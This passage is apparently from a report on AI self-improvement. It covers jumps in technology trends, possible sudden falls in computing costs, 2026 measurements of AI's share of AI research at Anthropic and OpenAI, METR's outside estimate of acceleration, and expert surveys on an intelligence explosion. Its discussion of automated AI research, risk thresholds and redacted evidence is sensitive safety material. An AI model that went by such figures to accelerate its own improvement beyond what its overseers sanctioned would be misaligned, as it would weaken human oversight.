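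Grace noticed a pattern that may explain this. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. An engineer can often greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles up, but it was inaccurate, carried little explosive and needed frequent new barrels. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. A price leaves less room for such trade-offs because it already reflects the money the builder had to spend.

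The size of a jump also depends on the trend people expected. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend if ships were growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. It was also a commercial failure, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

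### Why the ten events do not give a base rate

These results are hard to turn into a probability of a jump in computing prices. About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one clear jump of a century or more, but averaged over the years in each trend, the rate of such jumps was about 0.1% a year. Neither figure is a good estimate for a technology picked at random.

AI Impacts chose the trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. The topics also overlap, and four of the ten events come from three closely related trends in transatlantic speed. Some records cover thousands of years with very little data, which lowers the yearly rate of jumps, while others are short and may have missed jumps outside their period. Deciding which departures from trend were clear also took judgement, though Grace would be surprised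 if more careful work changed the list by more than three events. A more random sample would help, and Grace lists it among the open questions.

Changes in the growth rate around the jumps may be more useful to a forecaster than how often the jumps occurred. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for instance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic materials appeared and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes in growth a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden fall in computing costs would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards too, much as costs kept falling after the 1940s.

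Some jumps were also predictable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none could fly the 1,600 miles across the Atlantic without stopping. Once one had the range, a single flight raised the record speed for crossing the ocean to about four times that of the fastest liner. Missiles overtook aeroplanes in the same way in 1957, and Grace thinks that anyone who followed rocket speeds could have seen it coming. A new kind of computing hardware could likewise improve for years while remaining useless for AI, then become reliable enough to replace ordinary chips at a much lower price. Tracking that hardware's progress would give warning of the change, whereas tracking the average price of AI chips would not.

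### Where a sudden fall might come from

The best-documented candidate for a sudden fall in computing costs is a type of chip already on the market. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 gave about 1.9 times as much. Epoch AI warns that this comparison overstates the advantage of both chips, because it counts what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. Google has begun to sell its chips to other companies, and competition could force all prices down. If the average buyer got as much computing per dollar as the TPU v6e provides, computing per dollar would rise about 2.6-fold, which is less than ordinary progress brings in two and a half years.

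Buyers can switch to a better chip quickly. Nvidia's GB200, which gave nearly twice as much computing per dollar as the H100, accounted for a fifth of spending in its first quarter on sale and almost half in the next. A much cheaper chip might therefore lower the average price of computing within a year, if manufacturers could make enough of them. However, gains between chip generations have been far smaller than tenfold.

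More radical designs might do better, at least for part of the work. A manufacturer could build one trained model's parameters permanently into a chip, so that the chip would not have to keep fetching them from memory. This might make the model very cheap to run, and developers could then afford many more copies of it as AI researchers, all with the same fixed ability. But the chip could not be used for training, and every new model would need a new chip. If making the chip took months, it would add to the generation time of any improvement loop that relied on it.

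Optical and analogue chips would do arithmetic with light or with continuously varying voltages. They could make multiplication, which is most of what a neural network does, much cheaper. But Epoch AI notes that overall performance also depends on software, memory and the connections between chips. If arithmetic accounted for 80% of the cost of a task and became free, the task would still cost a fifth as much as before. Quantum computers are a more distant prospect, because their known large speed-ups are for special problems such as factoring, which are not known to include training a neural network.

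None of these radical designs is among the 24 chips in Epoch AI's price data, which leave out several smaller makers. Until one is on sale in large numbers, any estimate of its price for real AI work is mostly guesswork.

A glut of chips could lower rental prices without any new technology. If investors lost confidence and AI companies stopped expanding, owners might rent out chips for little more than the cost of running them. But AI companies are the main customers for these chips, so computing would become cheap just when many of them had less to spend. The developers who still had money would benefit most.

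On this evidence, a two- or threefold fall within a year or so is quite plausible, through competition, a new generation of chips or a glut. A sudden tenfold fall in the price of general AI computing looks unlikely in any given year. AI Impacts describes the gains of the 25 years before 2017 as fairly even, and even the break in the 1940s was mainly a change in how fast costs fell. The probability over several decades is harder to judge, since the record includes only one technology as important as the electronic computer.

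A lasting change in how fast computing gets cheaper is more likely than a single large fall in price, and could matter more. Over twenty years, the growth rate of 1975–1985 would multiply computing per dollar by about 75, today's rate by about 2,900, and the rate of 1985–1995 by nearly three million. A long-range forecast that assumes one steady rate is therefore very uncertain, even if the price never falls suddenly.

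## Measurements of AI's part in AI research

Records of computing prices go back more than a century, but most measurements of AI's part in AI research date from 2026, and most come from AI companies studying themselves. Anthropic's AI system, Claude, writes 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90%, according to The Decoder. Yet Anthropic estimated in August that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

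The two statements don't conflict, because they are about different things. People often confuse four measures:

- the share of code that AI writes
- the share of research tasks that AI can do or lead
- researchers' productivity, or how much more a person gets done with AI than without it
- the pace of AI progress itself, or how fast new systems improve on old ones

Only the last shows whether self-improvement is speeding up AI, and a large change in the share of code may hardly affect it.

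### From 90% of the code to a 12% speed-up

Suppose AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code, and researchers there used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding. They still have to explain what they want, check and fix the AI's code, and write the remaining 10%, which is probably the hardest part. If all this takes ten hours, what used to be a week's work takes 30 hours instead of 40, so each researcher gets a third more done.

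Research speeds up by less than a third, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of research may rise with labour to the power 0.55 and with computing to the power 0.45. If computing stays the same, a third more labour gives

1.33^0.55 ≈ 1.17

so software improves 17% faster. Better algorithms are only part of AI progress, however. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60% or 80%, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more data. With a share of 70%, the pace of AI progress as a whole is multiplied by

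0.7 × 1.17 + 0.3 ≈ 1.12

| | Coding takes half as long | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' productivity | 1.33 times | 2 times |
| Pace of software progress | 1.17 times | 1.46 times |
| Pace of AI progress | 1.12 times | 1.32 times |

Even if coding took no time, AI would progress only about a third faster. *My picture of the present in AI* uses similar reasoning to estimate that making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up AI progress by only 15 to 20%.

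The example assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. But when code takes less effort to write, they may run experiments they would otherwise have skipped, so the true gain could be larger.

### How much of the research AI can lead

Anthropic divides building an AI model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results. Measures of code mostly cover engineering. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that covers both. On this index, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

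According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of automation on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. None of the work reached AL5, but AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

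Claude was in effect grading itself, so the 26% may be too high or too low. The rise since February is more reliable, because a constant bias would have affected both months in the same way. But the index doesn't measure time saved. A researcher who spends all day supervising Claude on a task that used to take a day has saved no time, even though Claude led the work.

Anthropic also tested research judgement by comparing Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In Tadepalli's model, progress could slow if AI never learns to do this kind of work, so the improvement matters more than another rise in the share of code written by AI.

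OpenAI measures how often its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) succeed at work its researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate for agents working without help on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in November. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference (running finished models).

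An average like 46% is a poor guide to how an agent would do on whole projects, which need many kinds of work. If an agent had to do one task of each of these two types, and success at one didn't affect the other, it would complete both about 20% of the time and need a person's help the rest of the time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, shows how much help agents needed over the first half of the year. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

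By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. The agents may still have done less than three quarters of the research, because an agent may spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or on something nobody would have paid a person to do. OpenAI also found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

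### Trials and surveys of productivity

The most direct way to measure productivity is to let people use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, and not on others. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 open-source developers and 246 tasks (METR, 2025). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%.

The trial is out of date as a measure of AI's abilities, since the developers used older systems such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and part of the slowdown came from their inexperience with AI tools. Its finding about self-perception has held up better. The developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect, although they had just done the work. The trial is also a reason to be careful with counts of code, because developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI.

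METR later repeated the trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first one, and METR (2026) reports that newer systems seem to speed people up. The size of the effect is uncertain because, by 2026, many developers preferred not to work without AI, which made it hard to assign them tasks at random. If they hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial underestimates the effect. No controlled trial has measured the effect of the latest systems on researchers at a leading AI company.

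Surveys are easier to run, but they rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which were too high in the 2025 trial. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Respondents also recalled that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, around the time when METR's trial found a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, but METR still sees reasons to doubt answers this high.

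METR (2026) also criticised a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and objected to how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Kwa avoids asking people how productive they feel and works backwards from their output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and that AI helps them with nothing else. If coding and other research work are neither strong complements nor strong substitutes, productivity rises by

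8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The result hardly changes under other assumptions about how well code can replace other work. Here σ measures this substitution, as it does for labour and computing.

| σ | Code written per hour of coding | Time spent coding | Researchers' productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (in between) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 (substitutes) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

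If coding and researchers' other work are complements, researchers soon have enough code and move to the other work, so they can have written eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller gain per hour produces the same increase. The two cannot be perfect complements, because researchers could then have written at most twice as much code, even if coding took no time.

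This rules out the fixed mix of work in the earlier example, at least for Anthropic, provided that the new code is as useful as the old. Kwa doubts that it is quite as useful. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same purpose, a rough central estimate from the 2025 trial, the eightfold increase in code is equivalent to a 4.4-fold increase. In a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, productivity then rises by a factor of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also write code of little use because writing it has become easy or fun. At METR, for example, staff have redone a project's entire statistical method just to check one result.

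Kwa's best guess, after allowing for all this, is about 2.5. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast, which fits Anthropic's statement in April that the speed-up was "well short of" a doubling. The estimate covers only AI's help with code, so total productivity may be higher.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The most thorough study of the pace itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, training computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the data included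 scores for models Anthropic had not released, though METR didn't ask to use those models itself.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

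When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less finely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models, but it doesn't know which explanation is right.

Most of the team concluded from all the evidence, including some they could not publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate applies only to tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can grade, and it is unclear how far the gains extend to open-ended work. Anthropic's models also now score so highly on many of the tests that their results barely differ.

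METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing as an explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR guessed, rather than calculated, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

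If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes progress about 1.67 times as fast. Under the earlier example's assumptions, that would require AI to make researchers about 3.4 times as productive. This is more than Kwa's figure of 2.5 for coding alone in the spring, but much less than staff reported in informal polls in October, when they said the best internal model made them on average about 12 times as fast at their own work. A true twelvefold gain would make AI progress about three times as fast, which is at the top of METR's range.

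Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors speed up their own work. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing between safety work and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about it.

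METR's access showed that Anthropic's public statements lagged behind its private ones. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In a separate study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

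### Whether the acceleration is real

Some sceptics, such as the writer Ramez Naam, doubt that AI progress has accelerated as much as Anthropic's figures suggest. Parts of METR's analysis support them. Estimates as low as 1.1 fit the data, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal rate would look like an acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the doubling convincing but accepts that someone who saw only publicly released models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace.

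The best evidence for a lasting change in the trend comes from the unreleased models, which METR placed on the same timeline as the others by using the date when most Anthropic employees could first use them. Mowshowitz notes that adding the newest ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A single very large training run is an unlikely explanation, because METR is confident that training computing had not grown faster than before. Some acceleration at Anthropic is therefore likely, but the factor of two is much less certain. The data cover only Anthropic, so similar outside measurements of its competitors would help show whether the change is general.

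### Gains lost between rounds

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI helps to improve AI, but calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because friction uses up part of each gain. For example, a study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. A reader of Kwa's article described a similar loss at a later stage. The reader's team could test more product ideas, and more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before.

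METR's estimate of the pace already includes these losses. If bad code or useless experiments had wasted most of AI's contribution, Anthropic's models would not have improved much faster, however much code the company wrote. The index is therefore a better answer to Lambert than any count of lines or tasks, and it suggests that much of the benefit has remained so far.

Losses could still grow as AI takes over the easier work, because the tasks it does badly then take up more of researchers' time. OpenAI expects these tasks to become the important bottlenecks. Computing may also become scarcer relative to labour. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't judge that finding because Anthropic redacted the details. In Burtsev's model, a loop with losses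 can still accelerate if enough of each gain survives.

### Commercial interest in the claim

Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the AI industry, points to the commercial interest behind claims of self-improvement. A company looks more valuable to investors if its product seems to be building its own successor, and reporting that AI wrote a large share of the code also advertises the AI tool. This is a good reason to distrust figures that a company chooses, calculates and publishes itself. The 26% and the 46% are both such figures, and outsiders can't repeat either measurement.

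But the companies' interests don't all favour a high number. Anthropic's safety rules contain a threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress, which gives it a reason to keep its estimate below two, and its public estimate in August was lower than METR's. The staff survey that METR criticised had also been used as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's September figures came out as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules. A critic could reply that warning about a powerful product also advertises its power, and measurements can't establish a company's motives.

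An independent assessment is a better protection than guessing at motives. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and kept control of its methods and conclusions. But it was not fully independent, because it needed Anthropic's permission to see the data and acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Salvaggio's objection therefore still applies to METR's report to some extent, but much less than to the companies' own figures.

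### Faster progress and self-sustaining progress

The improvement loop clearly exists, because AI helps to build the systems that replace it. It writes most of the code at Anthropic, and it runs and checks experiments at OpenAI. AI probably also speeds up progress, at least on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, but the evidence for this is weaker, and the speedup could be anything from slight to nearly threefold.

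None of the measurements shows that the loop could sustain itself without more computing and staff, because both were growing while AI got better. Anthropic was hiring, and Kwa estimates that computing is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that alone multiplies research input by

3^0.45 ≈ 1.64

each year. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company notes that its computing had grown significantly too, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from AI agents.

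Researchers seem to have little computing to spare. In August, OpenAI restricted the use of its new Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the number of chips assigned to one kind of training for Astra fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing. If computing is already this valuable to researchers, a fixed supply of chips could well hold back a much larger workforce of AI researchers.

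Cunningham and colleagues' thresholds allow a rough test. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points by the summer of 2026, so a 3.4-fold gain in productivity comes to about 8% per point. That is little more than half of the 15% the loop would need if software efficiency triples each year. But if efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the threshold is only 7%, and the loop might already be strong enough.

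## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

Companies have only recently begun to measure how much AI speeds up their research, but researchers have published forecasts of AI for decades. Many of the dates are so distant that the forecasters seem to have left out both self-improvement and sudden falls in computing costs, though they may instead have considered both and doubted them, or answered a question that left no room for either. To tell these cases apart, we need to know whom each pollster questioned and the wording of the questions.

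### Progress in one's own subfield

Shanahan's estimate, which implied 180 more years, was of past progress. Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson asked about 15 researchers, mostly people he met at conferences and workshops, how far their subfield had come in twenty years, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human ability. He also asked many of them whether the pace had changed. In hindsight, people tend to name the areas that succeeded, so he asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier.

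The table gives most of the answers, which AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) also lists. The last column extrapolates each answer linearly.

| Respondent | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | none | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | none | 180 |
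| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | not recorded | over 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | not recorded | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | already past human level | not recorded | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | slower | 180 |
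| David Kelley, 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | not recorded | over 3,980 |

An answer of 5% in 2012 gives exactly the median of 372 years that AI Impacts calculated, counting from 2020. It implies 400 years in all, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020:

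20 / 0.05 − 20 − 8 = 372

Linear extrapolation ignores changes of pace, and respondents' views of the pace changed during the poll. Nobody Hanson asked in 2012 had noticed an acceleration, but from mid-2015 onwards, all three people who commented on the pace had noticed one within the previous five years. In language, the extrapolation soon failed. Kautz's answer in 2016 implied another 180 years, but by 2020 GPT-3 could hold a coherent conversation. Cardie's estimate of progress in the same field was twice Kautz's, which implies a wait a century shorter, so the method was unreliable even where the experts knew the subject well.

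None of these researchers gave Hanson a date. Shanahan described the past and Hanson made the forecast, so Shanahan can't have left self-improvement out of it. Hanson had considered sudden progress. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks AI progress is unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning.

### Long careers and narrow fields

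In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators asked machine-learning researchers a similar question, but about the whole time each person had worked in their subfield. The answers varied greatly with the length of that time. Among people with less than ten years in their subfield, the median extrapolated date for human-level AI was 24 years after 2020. It was 86 years after 2020 for those with at least ten years and 142 years after for those with at least twenty, though only eight people were in the last group.

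Accelerating progress could produce this pattern even if everyone judged the past correctly. Suppose a subfield covers 5% of the distance to human ability in fifteen years and another 15% in the next five. A researcher who was there for all twenty years has seen 20% covered, and at that rate the remaining 80% would take another 80 years. One who arrived for the last five years has seen 15% covered, and at that rate the remainder would take only about 27 years. The veteran knows more about the field but makes a worse forecast, because the slow early years pull down the average. AI Impacts also mentions the possibility that newer researchers overrate the progress they have seen.

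Working in a narrow field was also associated with answers that implied later dates, but the difference was much smaller than for a long career. The median was 32 years for people who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole, and 44 years for those who named something narrower, such as robotics.

### Researchers who work on general AI

AI Impacts compared AGI researchers' predictions with those of other AI researchers, using a collection of public predictions assembled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median date for human-level AI of 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, calculated that about 85% of the AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner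 than the median AI researcher did.

The samples are tiny, with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from others, so 85% of the AGI researchers' statements is only about 11. A colleague of Grace's sorted people into the groups quickly, using general knowledge and web searches. The statements also span at least twelve years, so people who made later ones had seen progress that earlier forecasters had not.

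Grace gives three possible reasons why AGI researchers expect AGI sooner than others do. They may be closer to the work and know something that others don't. They may underestimate how long their own project will take, as most people do. Or optimists may be more likely to choose AGI as a career, which would produce the gap even if both groups were equally well informed. Grace finds it hard to imagine that this last effect plays no part, but the distribution of predicted dates fits all three explanations about equally well.

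AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* puts the bias from career choice at no more than about two decades, the whole gap between AGI researchers' forecasts and other people's. Most other plausible causes of the gap, such as wishful thinking, would also make AGI researchers more optimistic, so career choice should not explain more than the whole gap. The limit could be too low if better knowledge makes AGI researchers more cautious, because that caution would hide part of a larger bias.

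Some optimistic AI researchers move into AGI research, which can also leave those who remain slightly too pessimistic as a group. AI Impacts expects this effect to be small because the remaining group is much larger. People volunteered these predictions instead of answering a common question, so nobody can tell from the 18-year gap whether the later forecasts left out self-improving AI research and sudden falls in computing costs.

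### What 2,778 authors expected of an intelligence explosion

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about self-improvement directly in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023 they surveyed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 replied, 15% of those they reached. People in industry were less likely to take part than academics.

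AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave some respondents a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion and asked how likely it was to be broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. Within less than five years, this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast.

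| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of 299 respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

The median answer was "about even", as it had been in 2022. A different group gave a median chance of 20% that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within two years of human-level AI, and 80% within thirty. A third group put the chance of AI vastly better than people at all professions at 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Most respondents, then, accepted that machine intelligence would eventually speed up progress a great deal but doubted that it would do so quickly.

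All three questions concern a world in which AI already does nearly all research or every human task, so the answers don't show whether respondents allowed for AI's help with research when they estimated how soon such AI would arrive. For that estimate, Grace and colleagues told them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The instruction doesn't mention AI doing part of the research.

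Other answers suggest that many respondents saw automated AI research as a late result of AI progress rather than a cause of it. The combined forecast gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2047, but it gave a later date for an even chance of fully automating the job of AI researcher. That date was also later than the one for surgeons. Different groups of respondents forecast human-level AI and the automation of AI researchers, so the gap does not show that any individual was inconsistent. When respondents named a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics. They also skipped the question about automating AI researchers more often than any other.

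Between 2022 and 2023, however, the typical predicted date for automating AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier among people who answered the same version of the question. The date for surgeons moved 6 years earlier, and the date for lorry drivers hardly changed.

Grace and colleagues also repeated Hanson's kind of extrapolation. At a constant pace, the median respondent's own subfield would reach human level in 19 years, although 60% of respondents had seen faster progress in the second half of their careers than in the first. When asked directly about human-level AI, respondents gave it an even chance of arriving within 24 years. This is longer than the 19 years extrapolated from their own experience, so their forecasts show no clear allowance for acceleration. They may still have allowed for it, because human-level AI had to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and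 the hardest tasks could take much longer than the typical subfield.

### The price of computing in the same survey

Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if one of five inputs had been halved: researchers' effort, work on training data, funding, progress in algorithms, or the fall in the cost of computing. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most.

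The comparison favours computing, because "half" the growth in computing per dollar meant half on a logarithmic scale. If computing per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, it rises about 58-fold in ten years, and half of that on a logarithmic scale is only a 7.6-fold rise. Respondents therefore had to imagine 7.6 times less computing per dollar by the end of the decade, but only half as much funding. Many also answered that progress would have been unaffected or would have stopped completely, so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

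Even so, the answers show that AI researchers as a group know how much falling computing prices have helped AI progress. If their forecasts leave out sudden price falls, it is probably not because they think computing doesn't matter. But Grace and colleagues report no question about a sudden future fall, and researchers who credit past progress to steadily falling prices may well assume that prices will keep falling steadily.

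### A thirteen-year shift in fourteen months

In the 2022 survey, the forecast date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2060. In the 2023 survey, fourteen months later, it was 2047, though it had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The addition of more conferences in 2023 didn't cause the shift, since respondents from the two original conferences gave almost the same dates as the full sample. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and respondents had seen a year of broad progress.

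Changes in wording moved the dates even more. The combined forecast for human-level AI was 17 years away among respondents who gave the year by which it had a 50% chance of existing, and 34 years away among those who gave the chance for particular years. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, although an AI that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job. People who had worked out a model of AI progress, whether or not it included the two drivers, would probably have given more consistent answers.

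### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Several of the survey's forecasts have already turned out too late, most clearly in mathematics. One milestone was for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, without further human input. The combined forecast did not give this an even chance until after 2047. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, September 2026).

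The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The milestone didn't have to be a Millennium problem, though, and in December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). The forecast was therefore more than twenty years too late.

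Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could fine-tune an existing language model from a one-sentence request. Agents like those in the NanoGPT test, which found ways to speed up a small model's training, could probably do this already. Respondents also expected AI to be able to find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software by 2033. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries and patched bugs it had found in some of them. That probably meets the milestone too, although the survey required the AI to work from a one-sentence instruction.

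Another milestone is for AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems worthy of the best journals. It is less clear whether AI has reached this one, because it would also have to choose the theorems. Researchers haven't always erred in the same direction. For 15 of the 18 tasks in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, they predicted later dates in 2023 than in 2016.

The failed forecasts don't show which cause respondents underestimated. As with the forecasts from 2012, it could have been growth in spending on computing rather than self-improving AI research or a sudden fall in computing costs.

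### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews let people explain their reasons, which tick-box surveys don't. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked every participant about self-improvement so that nobody would overlook it. They asked whether AI could feed back into its own development, and whether participants expected an intelligence explosion or doubted parts of the idea. They also asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research takes AI from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year.

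Of the 182 people invited, 25 accepted. Seven came from literature searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", eight from conference workshops on related topics, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five worked at other businesses or non-profit organisations.

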